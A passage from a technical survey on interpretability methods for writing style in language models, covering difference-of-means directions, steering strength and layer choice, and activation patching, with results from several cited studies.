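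| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | – | – |

The probe matched the difference of means at detecting concepts but was much worse at steering, as expected from the invented example. Choosing autoencoder features with the training labels made detection far better and steering slightly worse. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.698 and 0.731 on steering, well above every method in the table. A direction trained for both detection and steering, which Wu and colleagues call ReFT-r1, came closest to prompting, with 0.633 and 0.509.

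These results may not carry over to style. The concepts came from a list of autoencoder labels and included subjects such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and word counts detected them almost as well as the best directions. Also, GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts that contained the concept, while Gemma wrote the ones that did not, so each difference of means probably includes some of the difference between the two models' writing.

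The low scores for autoencoders may be partly due to bad labels. Wu and colleagues say that the existing labels mostly describe single words and miss more abstract properties, which would be a serious gap for style. Jørgensen and Hansen labeled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". Their steering scores were close to those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights, but still below those of prompting. They used only Gemma 2 9B and tested topics, not styles.

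### How the contrast texts define the direction

The same target texts give different directions with different contrast texts. For an author's voice, researchers have used three main kinds of contrast.

| Contrast | What mostly cancels | What remains in $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Texts by other authors | what all the authors have in common | the author's style and usual subjects |
| The model's neutral version of the same content | content | the author's style minus the model's default style |
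| A rewrite with one aspect reversed | content and, ideally, the other aspects | that aspect and any side effects of rewriting |

Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, used the second kind for the abstracts of scientific papers. They gave Qwen3 4B an outline of a paper, had it write an abstract in its default style, and subtracted the mean-pooled activation of that abstract from that of the author's abstract. They did not use other authors' abstracts for the contrast because researchers write about their own topics, so topic would remain in the vector.

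In their test, an authorship classifier picked the right one of 203 authors for 53.2% of real abstracts, compared with 0.5% for guessing. It was still right for 31.0% of the neutral abstracts, which the model wrote without any information about the author. Much of what identifies these authors is therefore what they write about.

The neutral contrast also has drawbacks. $v$ describes only how the author differs from Qwen, because habits they share cancel out. Any general difference between human abstracts and Qwen's will appear in every author's direction, so two authors' directions could look alike even if their styles have nothing else in common. $v$ may also retain some content, for instance if the author's abstract mentions a result that the outline leaves out.

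Wang and colleagues avoid mismatched texts by changing the model instead. They fine-tune a copy of the model on one style with LoRA, run the same input through the original and the copy, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then keep the eight largest principal components of these differences and take their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so a few odd texts have little effect on it. On Qwen2.5 7B, a mid-size model, they tested how difficult they could make an explanation. The difficulty score was 8.42 with the full method, 8.18 without the principal components, which are meant to remove noise, and 4.26 without averaging over tokens, so averaging mattered much more. The direction depends on what the fine-tuned copy learned, which can include the usual subjects of its training texts.

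### Seven aspects of an author's style

Tran and colleagues used the third kind of contrast to separate an author's style into seven aspects: tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface features. For each aspect, they had Llama 3.2 3B write four versions of the author's text with that aspect reversed, for instance by making figurative language literal. An aspect's direction is the activation of the author's text minus the average activation of the four rewrites that reverse it.

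To check whether the rewrites changed only what they should, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate how much each one had changed on six aspects, excluding surface features. Purity is the share of 200 rewrites in which the intended aspect changed most. In a separate test, the researchers steered the model with one direction at a time and used Wegmann's style embedding to measure how close the output came to the target author's style.

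| Aspect | Purity | Style score when steering with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.985 | 0.310 |
| Tone | 0.935 | 0.427 |
| Syntax | 0.870 | 0.333 |
| Perspective | 0.635 | 0.403 |
| Figurative language | 0.505 | 0.463 |
| Structure | 0.255 | 0.399 |

A rewrite can change only the words, but changing the structure usually changes the sentences and words too. The purity of the "structure" direction is not far above the 0.17 expected by chance, so it is mostly a mixture. However, impure directions were not worse for steering. Vocabulary, the purest of the six, had the lowest score, and figurative language had the highest. This is probably because a rewrite that changes many things at once leaves more of the author's style in the difference.

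The directions for different aspects turned out to be similar. Averaged over 15 authors, every pair had a clearly positive cosine. Tran and colleagues describe the first principal component of an author's directions as a shared backbone of authorship, and what is left of each direction after removing it as that aspect's residual. The residuals had 63% of the length of the full directions on average. This doesn't mean that the shared part accounts for only 37%. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up, and a residual of 0.63 goes with a shared part of

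$$\sqrt{1-0.63^2}\approx0.78$$

The length of the residual varies a lot by aspect. It is only 0.36 for tone and 0.37 for vocabulary, so those two directions consist mostly of the shared part. For figurative language, perspective and structure, the residual is at least 0.82 and is longer than the shared part.

The way the directions were built could explain much of the shared part. Each of an author's seven directions starts from the same human text and subtracts a Llama rewrite. Any general difference between that text and Llama's writing therefore appears in all seven directions, even if the rewrites have nothing to do with the aspects. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the backbone could partly reflect the rewriting model and suggest repeating the analysis with other models. Another test would be to compare the shared parts of different authors. If they are nearly parallel, they probably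 represent the difference between human writing and Llama's rather than any author's voice.

After removing the shared part, 60% of the pairs of residuals had negative cosines, which the paper interprets as conflict between aspects. Subtraction alone produces this pattern. If we subtract the mean from $n$ vectors, the remainders add up to zero, so if they are equally long their average cosine is

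$$-\frac{1}{n-1}$$

For six or seven aspects that is about −0.2. Removing a principal component that all the vectors share has a similar effect. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, gives an example from Moshi, a speech model. The directions for an angry and a happy voice had a cosine of 0.69, which fell to −0.56 after he removed the component shared by four emotions.

Steering gives better evidence that the residuals matter. Tran and colleagues kept the shared part $u$ fixed and added a multiple $\lambda$ of the merged residuals $r$:

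$$v(\lambda)=u+\lambda r$$

The style score was 0.267 with the shared part alone. Adding the residuals, scaled by $\lambda$, raised it to 0.339 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.359 at $\lambda=1.5$, and reversing them at $\lambda=-1$ lowered it to 0.153. A longer vector steers harder, but the residuals' direction matters too, because reversing them lengthens the vector about as much as adding them does. Without the shared part, the residuals scored below zero.

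The effect of the merging method is less certain. Tran and colleagues favor a rule that gives more weight to numbers that are large and agree across aspects. When combined with the shared part, residuals merged by this rule scored 0.339, while residuals merged by plain averaging scored 0.315. This gap of 0.024 could be partly noise, because scores in the $\lambda$ test dipped from 0.310 to 0.298 between $\lambda=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.75$ before rising again. In another test, merging four full directions with the same rule scored 0.485, only slightly more than figurative language alone.

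The researchers also measured, layer by layer, how often a text by the target author scored higher along each direction than a text by someone else. For most aspects, this happened most often in the middle layers, with perspective and tone peaking somewhere between layers 10 and 20 of 28. These results show where the directions separate authors, but not where Llama represents tone or perspective, because the directions contain a large shared part and, for perspective, many unintended changes.

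### One direction per style, or axes without labels

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, argue that one direction is enough for a style. They ran 10,000 instructions through a model with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that specified a style. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the last token's activations with and without the prompt. They used GPT-4 to judge which layer's direction worked best, then built that direction into the model's weights. The eight styles were happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap, and the main models had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

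In Xu and Sheng's results for Llama 3 8B, 95% of the edited model's answers had the requested style, compared with 99% for a system prompt. The system prompt's answers were also better, scoring 7.62 out of 10 against 7.13. These figures contradict the paper's claim that the edit produces the style much more consistently than a system prompt. The edit did better on mixtures. Adding the pessimistic and poetic directions together produced the mixed style 95% of the time, compared with 75% for a system prompt.

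Both runs use the same instruction, so this contrast holds the topic fixed. But only one prompt has a system message, and the model hasn't written anything yet at the point of comparison. The direction therefore reflects the system message's instruction to be poetic, and perhaps the presence of a system message. Giving the other run a neutral system message of the same length would be a better control.

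The result is compatible with that of Tran and colleagues. In a "happy" style, certain words, punctuation and tone usually occur together, so a single vector can represent them all. Authors, however, combine such habits in many different ways. Tran and colleagues found that splitting style into aspects had a smaller advantage over a single direction for formality than for authors' styles.

Both methods need someone to name the style first. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) instead had a model answer the same prompt 30 times, with enough randomness that the answers differed. They averaged each answer's token activations at the second-to-last layer and took the first two principal components of these averages. To interpret each component, they steered the model both ways along it and had Llama 3 8B name the difference between the outputs. Using a single prompt keeps the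 topic fairly constant, so the principal components are more likely to pick up style than they would be in a collection of novels.

The researchers compared the labels with 245 stylistic controls that people had requested on 20 prompts. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the components had a label close in meaning to one of the requests. The components covered 43.6% of what each person wanted, and the most that two components per prompt could have covered was 51.7%. When the same analysis used embeddings of the answers' text instead of the model's activations, the match rate was 38.4%. Some matches are due to chance, because labels such as "formality" suit almost any prompt. Comparing each label with the requests for a different prompt would show how many. When the researchers repeated the sampling with nine random seeds, 82.5% of the labels reappeared. This tests whether the labels are stable, but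 the vectors could still vary, because two different vectors could both get the label "formality".

The method failed on DeepSeek 7B, where only 35.3% of the labels matched, because the main components followed the structure of the answers more than their style. It also can't find a habit that is the same in all 30 answers, since that adds no variation. A difference of means between the model's answers and human ones would detect such a habit.

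### Checking that a direction is stable

One check is to measure how well individual pairs agree with the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) did this on Llama 2 7B Chat for 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences within pairs had a higher cosine with their average, and when the two classes were further apart along that average.

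Another is to split the texts into two halves, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine between the two. This split-half cosine depends on both agreement and the number of pairs. If each pair's difference has a cosine of $a$ with the true direction and the rest is independent noise spread over many dimensions, then with $n$ pairs in each half the expected cosine is about

$$c=\frac{na^2}{na^2+1-a^2}$$

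With $a=0.1$, this gives 0.50 for 100 pairs and 0.91 for 1,000. A direction can therefore be very stable even though it gives little information about any single text. With $a=0.3$, 100 pairs are enough to reach 0.91. The direction computed from all the texts is closer to the true direction than the one from either half, with an expected cosine of $\sqrt{2c/(1+c)}$, or 0.82 when $c$ is 0.5.

The halves must not share books. In the invented Melville and Conrad example, the subject vector $\tau$ was perpendicular to the author vector $\alpha$ and twice as long. If the researcher splits the excerpts at random, both halves contain the same books and the cosine can be close to 1. Now suppose that one half has *Moby-Dick* and *The Secret Agent* and the other has *Pierre* and *Typhoon*. The directions are then $2(\alpha+\tau)$ and $2(\alpha-\tau)$, and their cosine is

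$$\frac{\|\alpha\|^2-\|\tau\|^2}{\|\alpha\|^2+\|\tau\|^2}=\frac{1-4}{1+4}=-0.6$$

Kuli split his recordings into two halves by speaker for the same reason, and found that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers for both. The anger direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other and 0.60 with the surprise direction, so it barely distinguished anger from surprise. For sadness, the cosine between the two halves was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the closest other emotion. Steering towards sadness worked, while steering towards anger or surprise mostly produced a happy voice. The equivalent check for style is whether Melville's direction from one set of books is closer to his direction from another set than to Conrad's or Twain's.

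Cosines also need to be compared with a chance level. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.018 for the 3,072 dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B. As with the translated novels, this level is easy to exceed because activations vary mostly along a few dimensions. Shuffling the authors among the books and recomputing the direction many times gives a more realistic chance level, provided there are enough books.

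A low cosine, on the other hand, doesn't prove that two directions work differently. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fitted a direction that predicts which of two answers people prefer, once on each half of 941 users. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores on new pairs correlated at 0.92 and they were almost equally accurate. Suppose that texts vary along two dimensions, with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, yet their scores correlate at

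$$\frac{100-4}{100+4}\approx0.92$$

because the texts hardly differ on the second number. For reading style from activations, it is the scores that have to agree. Steering adds the whole vector, including the parts that hardly affect the scores, so there the cosine matters more, although Popp and colleagues found two nearly perpendicular vectors that steered about equally well.

The last check is whether the direction still works on new topics, for example when it is computed from the two sea books and tested on the two land books. AUC is the right measure here too, because a new topic can shift all the scores without changing their order. In the example with three numbers, a topic that adds 1 to the first number raises every score by 0.71, which puts the average clipped text on the old midpoint of 1.41.

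One can also compute a separate direction on each topic and compare the directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) did this across several question sets, with directions meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful to how it reaches its answers. In Qwen3.5 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were between 0.30 and 0.64, far above those of random directions, but steering with them had no effect on the model's behavior.

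## Steering with a style direction to test which layers matter

A direction that separates Melville's activations from Conrad's may not affect what the model writes. Steering with it at one layer at a time shows at which layers it does.

For an activation $h$ at a chosen layer, the intervention is

$$h'=h+s\,v$$

where $v$ is the style direction computed at that layer and $s$ is the strength. The residual stream carries the change on to later layers. Let $\Delta=h'-h$ be the displacement and $F(h)$ what the next layer adds to the stream. After the next layer, the displacement is

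$$\Delta+F(h+\Delta)-F(h)$$

After the next layer, the original steering vector is still present, along with that layer's response to it. Attention also spreads the effect to later tokens, which draw on the shifted activations of earlier ones.

Once a steered model has written one winding sentence, that sentence makes another more likely even without steering, so long outputs can make a weak effect look strong. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating no text and instead measuring how much the vector changes the log-probability of each of two continuations of the same passage, one winding and one clipped.

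### Setting the strength

If $v$ is a difference of means, a strength of 1 moves an activation by the full difference between the average activations for the contrast texts and the target texts. A much higher strength pushes the activation beyond the range usual for the author's own texts, so the model's behaviour there is weak evidence about ordinary writing.

But $s$ is a poor scale for comparing layers or models, because the vectors differ in length. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, computed vectors for 36 writing traits in two mid-size models. The average length was about 15 at layer 16 of Qwen2.5 7B and 29 at layer 20, but only about 2 and 4 at the same layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, solve this by measuring strength against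 the activations:

$$h'=h+c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, so $c=0.1$ shifts the activations by a tenth of their average length.

In the experiment by Popp and colleagues on Qwen3 4B, the author vectors computed by subtraction had an average length of 13.4 at layer 18, where the activations had an average length of 39.9. At $s=1$ the displacement is therefore

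$$\frac{13.4}{39.9}\approx0.34$$

or about a third of the activation's length. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, this turns the activation by about 19 degrees and lengthens it by only about 5%. The turn probably matters more, because each layer rescales its input before using it.

Displacements add up when a researcher steers several layers at once. Popp and colleagues' vectors had lengths of 13.4, 13.6 and 15.1 at layers 18, 19 and 20. If all three point the same way, their combined length is 42.1, or 85% of the length of an activation at layer 20. If they are at right angles, it is 24.3, or 49%. Both figures ignore how the layers respond to the steering. Steering three layers at strength 1 is therefore a much larger intervention than steering one layer at strength 1, and a fair comparison has to divide the strength among the layers.

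### Style, meaning, fluency and copying

*Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) set out a version of the method that later studies of style adopted. The study used the mid-size model Alpaca 7B and three sets of texts: restaurant reviews, emotional Reddit comments, and lines of Shakespeare with modern versions. For each style, the researchers took its average activation, subtracted the average for the other styles in the set, and added the result at layers 18 to 20. On 49 prompts that left room for opinion or description, the outputs moved towards the intended sentiment or emotion, as measured by automatic classifiers. Answers to 50 factual questions, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", barely changed. A steering test therefore needs prompts that can be answered in more than one way.

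Their sample outputs also contain problems that a style classifier would probably miss. Steering too hard towards sadness produced a character description that kept repeating the word "sadly". Steering with positive restaurant reviews turned an answer about family life in 1980 into an account of breakfast, lunch and dinner. Steering a definition of happiness towards Shakespeare added that "the soul duly commends itself to the Lord", changing the content as well as the style.

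In a later study by several of the same researchers, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), 190 participants gave more than 7,000 ratings of texts by a variant of Llama 3 8B, steered at every layer towards one of six emotions. On a scale from 0 to 7, perceived disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest strength, 0.35, and fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80. Surprise did not rise. Texts stayed about as easy to understand up to a strength of roughly 0.15, then became harder to understand. That threshold applies only to steering all layers at once, whereas Konen and colleagues' examples used strengths of 0.8 to 1.6 at three layers.

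An automatic emotion classifier's scores mostly tracked the human ratings as steering strength increased, with an average correlation of 0.78. But people also perceived more disgust and sadness in texts steered towards anger, while the classifier's scores for non-target emotions mostly stayed flat or fell. A scorer for one trait can easily miss changes in others. Emotional tone is a much simpler target than an author's voice, so these results don't show that readers would recognise Melville's voice in steered text.

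A test of author style therefore needs at least four separate scores:

- Style, from style embeddings and counted features.
- Meaning, by checking the output against the facts in the prompt. Popp and colleagues had a language model judge whether an abstract and an introduction belonged to the same paper, and it was right 99.3% of the time. The mismatched pairs came from unrelated papers, though, so this shows that the judge can detect a change of subject, not a wrong result.
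- Fluency, by ratings and by counting repetitions. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict, is unreliable here because "sadly sadly sadly" is very easy to predict.
- Copying, by finding the longest run of words that the output shares with the author's texts. A vector can't pass on whole sentences as examples in a prompt can, but a model that has memorised *Moby-Dick* might start reciting it when steered towards Melville.

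### The layer sweep and its controls

For Llama 3.2 1B, a sweep could cover all 16 layers, one at a time, with $c$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. With three kinds of vector and 100 prompts, that makes

$$16\times4\times3\times100=19{,}200$$

short texts, plus 100 without steering. The three vectors, all scaled to the same length, are the target author's, another author's and a random one.

The random vector tests whether any disturbance of that size would raise the style score. It is a weak control, for the same reason that random directions are a weak baseline for cosines. A direction computed from shuffled author labels and scaled to the same length is a stricter control.

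The wrong-author vector matters most when the contrast texts come from the model itself. Write the vectors for authors $A$ and $B$ as

$$v_A=g+a,\qquad v_B=g+b$$

where $g$ is the general shift from the model's default writing to human writing, and $a$ and $b$ are specific to each author. Suppose that a classifier attributes 6 percentage points more of the outputs to $A$ after steering with $v_A$, and 5 points more after steering with $v_B$. Then only about 1 point is due to $a$. The test should also work in the other direction, with $v_B$ raising the score for $B$ more than $v_A$ does.

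Layers can tolerate different amounts of steering, so it is better to compare them at equal fluency than at equal strength. For each trait, Subbiah and colleagues, for example, chose the layer and strength with the highest trait score among the settings that kept coherence at 75 or more out of 100. They tried only two layers, though, and judged each setting on five questions. As with probes, the researcher should choose the layer using one group of texts and report its score on another.

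### Author vectors in Qwen3 4B

Popp and colleagues compared steering at different layers for 203 computer science authors. They used only papers from 2022 or earlier, to avoid abstracts written by a modern language model. Qwen received an outline of a paper and had to write the abstract in the author's style. The only information about that style came from three of the author's other abstracts.

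The steering experiments tested two kinds of vector. The hand-computed vector is the average difference between the author's three abstracts and Qwen's neutral versions of them. A separate network produces the learned vectors, one for each layer, from an embedding of the three abstracts. This network is trained so that adding its vectors to Qwen raises the probability Qwen gives to the author's real abstract. It also sets the length of each vector, so there is no steering strength to choose. A second network predicts LoRA weights instead of vectors.

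The researchers measured style with their authorship classifier, which embeds an abstract and finds the three nearest abstracts by known authors. It identifies the right author for 31.0% of neutral abstracts and 53.2% of real ones, which leaves a useful range of 22.2 points. When the researchers used a fine-tuned model to apply an author's style to other people's papers, the classifier picked the intended author only 0.3% of the time. Either the classifier can't recognise a style on an unfamiliar subject, or the model didn't transfer the style.

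| Method | Right author | Preferred to the real abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral abstract | 31.0% | 97.9% |
| Three examples in the prompt | 28.1% | 91.5% |
| Hand-computed vectors | 34.5% | 94.3% |
| Learned vectors | 35.0% | 89.6% |
| Predicted LoRA weights | 36.5% | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuned model with three examples | 49.8% | 38.1% |
| Real abstract | 53.2% | – |

The hand-computed vectors raised the score by 3.5 points over the neutral abstracts, or seven abstracts out of 203. On 328 new authors, they raised it from 22.9% to 26.2%, or by 11 abstracts. The effect is small, but it appeared in both groups, which makes it less likely to be pure chance.

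The preference scores come from a language model that compared each abstract with the human author's own. It chose Qwen's neutral abstracts 97.9% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation of the author should score about 50%. The slightly lower scores under steering may therefore partly reflect closer imitation. Closer imitation can't explain the fine-tuned model's score of 38.1%, which is below 50%, and Popp and colleagues found frequent repetitions in that model's abstracts.

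The comparison of layers had fewer settings than a full sweep:

| Intervention | Layers | Test data | Right author | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-computed vectors | 18–20 | validation | 36.0% | – |
| Hand-computed vectors | 20–22 | validation | 35.0% | – |
| Hand-computed vectors | all 36 | validation | 2.5% | – |
| Learned vectors | 18–20 | test | 34.0% | 97.5% |
| Learned vectors | all 36 | test | 35.0% | 89.6% |
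| Predicted LoRA weights | 18–20 | test | 36.5% | 91.3% |
| Predicted LoRA weights | all 36 | test | 34.5% | 71.4% |

The validation scores used a strength of 1, while the 34.5% in the first table is the test score at 0.875. The gap between layers 18–20 and 20–22 is only two abstracts, too small to favor either band. The drop to 2.5% when all 36 layers are steered is a real difference. Popp and colleagues suggest that displacements accumulated until the activations no longer resembled anything from training. But steering 36 layers at full strength also involves 12 times as many additions as steering three. A run with a twelfth of the strength at each layer would show whether the extra layers or the greater total strength caused the drop.

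Steering every layer is probably not harmful in itself, because the learned vectors worked when applied at all 36 layers. At layers 18 to 20, they were 18% to 36% as long as the activations, roughly similar to the hand-computed vectors. Training can make the vectors at different layers compensate for each other, or keep them short at layers where strong steering does more harm.

### Different vectors, similar effects

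The learned and hand-computed vectors were nearly perpendicular, with average cosines of −0.03 at layer 18, −0.05 at layer 19 and −0.04 at layer 20. The learned vectors' length was spread over most of the 2,560 numbers, while much of the hand-computed vectors' length came from a few. Yet their style scores differed by only one abstract. Popp and colleagues conclude that at least two unrelated directions can support an author's style.

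That conclusion needs the wrong-author control, which they acknowledge is missing. Both kinds of vector may just push Qwen towards human writing in general. The classifier learned from human abstracts, so removing some of Qwen's habits might make it easier for the classifier to match an abstract to the right author by subject alone. The hand-computed vectors are especially open to this explanation because each one comes from only three abstracts. If each abstract's difference has a cosine of 0.3 with the author's true direction and the rest is independent noise, the average of three has an expected cosine of only about 0.48. The general shift towards human writing is common to all three differences, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

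Moskvoretskii and colleagues found something similar for character traits in OLMo 3 7B, a mid-size model. They computed three directions for "evil", one each from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The cosine between any two was below 0.5, but steering with each one raised the trait score, by an average of 9.9 to 12.8 points out of 100.

They also computed directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points during the model's pretraining. Directions that worked for steering appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour was still hard to steer at the end. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished chat model. Impoliteness is the closest of these traits to style as defined here, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment for an author's voice. If voice behaves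 similarly, successful steering is weak evidence that a researcher has found the exact direction the model uses.

Alternative directions don't always work as well as the original, however. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, 2026) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in two mid-size models. At layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, they also trained new vectors at right angles to the originals, and these improved reasoning less.

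### Styles that are hard to steer

Subbiah and colleagues found that some traits were much easier to steer than others. In both of their models, the ten most steerable traits included bullet points, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and words in capitals. The ten least steerable included rhyme, conditional sentences, third-person perspective and screenplay style. They suggest that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text. This makes sense for rhyme, because the same vector is added at every token, not just at the ends of lines. It fits less well with rhetorical questions and capitals, which appear only in some places. They also suggest that the steerable traits are closer to how language models usually write, which may be the better explanation.

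Vectors computed from answers to short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking, often worked less well when the researchers used them for summaries and emails. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly, but the style of a tweet became stronger. A different language model scored each kind of task, on a different scale, so the scoring may explain part of the change. The equivalent test for an author's style is to compute the direction from novels and use it when the model writes letters or essays.

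Combining traits caused further losses. With two vectors at once, the average trait score fell by between 16 and 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and method. The methods that kept the text most coherent scaled each vector to length 1, averaged them and multiplied the result by a fixed strength $\alpha$:

$$h'=h+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{v_j}{\|v_j\|}$$

With four traits, each vector gets a quarter of the strength it would get alone, and if the vectors are at right angles, the total displacement is half as long. This probably explains much of why traits weakened and coherence improved as the researchers added more traits. A vector computed from an author's texts already combines the author's habits, so there is no need to combine separate vectors. The same trade-off still applies, because a longer vector expresses each habit more strongly but disturbs the activations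 more.

### What later layers do to an added vector

Sinii and colleagues added a vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math 7B and tracked how it shifted each token's hidden state in later layers. One layer later, the shifts were still very similar across tokens, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average shift. The similarity then fell but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again towards the final layers. The tokens' shifts therefore kept a common direction, although that direction changed from layer to layer.

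They also trained a separate vector for each later layer. As an early vector passed through the network, it soon became nearly perpendicular to the later layers' own vectors. Steering at different layers still gave similar gains in accuracy. By the end of the network, the average displacements from all layers except the last were similar, with cosines of at least 0.75.

The last layer worked differently. No layers remain after it, so the model converts the displaced activation directly into scores for the next token. Leaving out the final rescaling, with $U$ as the matrix that does the conversion, the scores are

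$$U(h+s\,v)=Uh+s\,Uv$$

Steering the last layer adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the context. In Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the trained vector mainly made answers begin with "To". Adding "To" to the unsteered model's prompts raised its accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

Steering at the last layer could easily mislead a study of style. Suppose the steering vector raises the semicolon's logit by 1.6. This multiplies its odds by about five, so a probability of 1% becomes about 5%. The text may then score as more winding even if its sentences are no more complex. To test for this, one can raise the logits of the same few tokens directly, without steering, and see whether the style score rises as much.

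### What the best steering layer shows

Several studies steer in the middle layers, but few tested a wide range of layers. Konen and colleagues chose layers 18 to 20 based on a small preliminary study and on sentiment probes that were almost perfect there, but those probes already had an AUC of at least 0.97 from layer 3 onwards. Popp and colleagues tried layers 18 to 20, 20 to 22 and all 36, but no early or late band. Subbiah and colleagues and Moskvoretskii and colleagues used only layers 16 and 20, based on earlier work. The same layer number also falls at different relative depths in different models. Layer 20 is 56% of the way through Qwen3 4B and 71% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B.

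Even a full sweep of the layers would not show where the model stores style. Suppose that in a 16-layer model, layer 4 detects that a passage is winding, and layers 11 and 12 use this to favour long sentences. The residual stream carries the information in between. Steering might work at any layer from 4 to 10, because a vector added at any of these can reach layers 11 and 12. It might work best at layer 9, because a vector added there passes through fewer layers that could distort it. The effect would then peak at layer 9 even though that layer does nothing with style.

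The best layers for detecting a concept can also differ from the best layers for steering. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, difference of means detected concepts equally well at layers 10 and 20 but steered much better at layer 10. The best layers also depend on the kind of vector. Popp and colleagues ran all their tests on Qwen3 4B, and steering all 36 layers ruined the result with one kind of vector but not with the other.

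The layer where steering stops working may be more informative than the layer where it works best. In the invented model, a vector would work up to layer 10 and then lose its effect, which suggests that layers 11 and 12 respond to it. Each layer has its own vector, though, so the layer 12 vector could just be a poor one. Trying the layer 10 vector at layer 12 would help check this. Steering at the last few layers may still raise the style score by favouring certain tokens.

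## Patching and removing components to see what the model uses

Unlike steering, which adds a vector constructed by a researcher, activation patching inserts only activations the model computed itself. Patching and ablation can show what a model's output depends on, but few researchers have applied them to style, and the results are easy to misread.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes patching as three runs. With the two bridge passages, they would be:

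1. Clean run. The model processes the winding passage, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. Corrupted run. The model processes the clipped passage, and the researcher records the output.
3. Patched run. The model processes the clipped passage again, but at one layer the researcher replaces some of its activations with the saved ones. The remaining layers then run as usual.

Let $s$ be the log-probability of a winding continuation minus that of a clipped one. The recovery is

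$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{corrupt}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{corrupt}}}\times100\%$$

Suppose $s$ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching layer 6. The recovery is 3/6, or 50%, so the patch moved the model's preference halfway towards the winding continuation.

The percentage becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are almost equal. If they are 0.3 and 0.2, a patch that raises the score by 0.4 has a recovery of 400%. One such pair among nine pairs at 50% raises the average to 85%. Dividing the total change across all pairs by the total gap is safer. If the other nine pairs all have the scores in the first example, this gives 27.4/54.1, or 51%. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) replaces a denominator of zero with 1, which prevents division by zero but doesn't help with very small denominators.

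The direction of the patch matters too. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. If two attention heads both detect long sentences and either one is enough to produce the winding continuation, restoring one brings the continuation back, but corrupting one changes nothing.

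Patching is harder for style because texts in different styles rarely line up word by word. The clipped bridge passage has about 19 tokens and the winding one about 40. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, copies activations only up to the length of the shorter text. Here, that would replace the activation for "rose" with the one for "some", since each is the third word of its passage. It would also replace the activations at every token of the clipped passage, so whichever layer the researcher patched, the remaining layers would continue from the first half of the winding passage. To learn anything about layers, the researcher has to patch only some tokens, one direction or the output of one component.

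### Directions that classify well but change little

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts patched single directions in the Pythia models, a family of decoders, using sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, used 29 grammatical tasks. In one of them, "The author near the senators" calls for "is" and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations for the two sentences and $a$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

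$$h'=h_b+\big((h_s-h_b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

This gives $h_b$ the same value along $a$ as $h_s$ and leaves the rest of $h_b$ unchanged. The effect is the logarithm of the factor by which the patch multiplies the odds of the second sentence's verb. For example, if "is" and "are" have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 before the patch and 0.2 and 0.6 after it, the odds of "are" over "is" rise from 1/8 to 3, and the effect is $\log 24\approx3.2$.

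For each layer, the researchers took the part of the sentence where the patch worked best, then averaged over layers. These are the results for Pythia 1B:

| Direction | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to change the output | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
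| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

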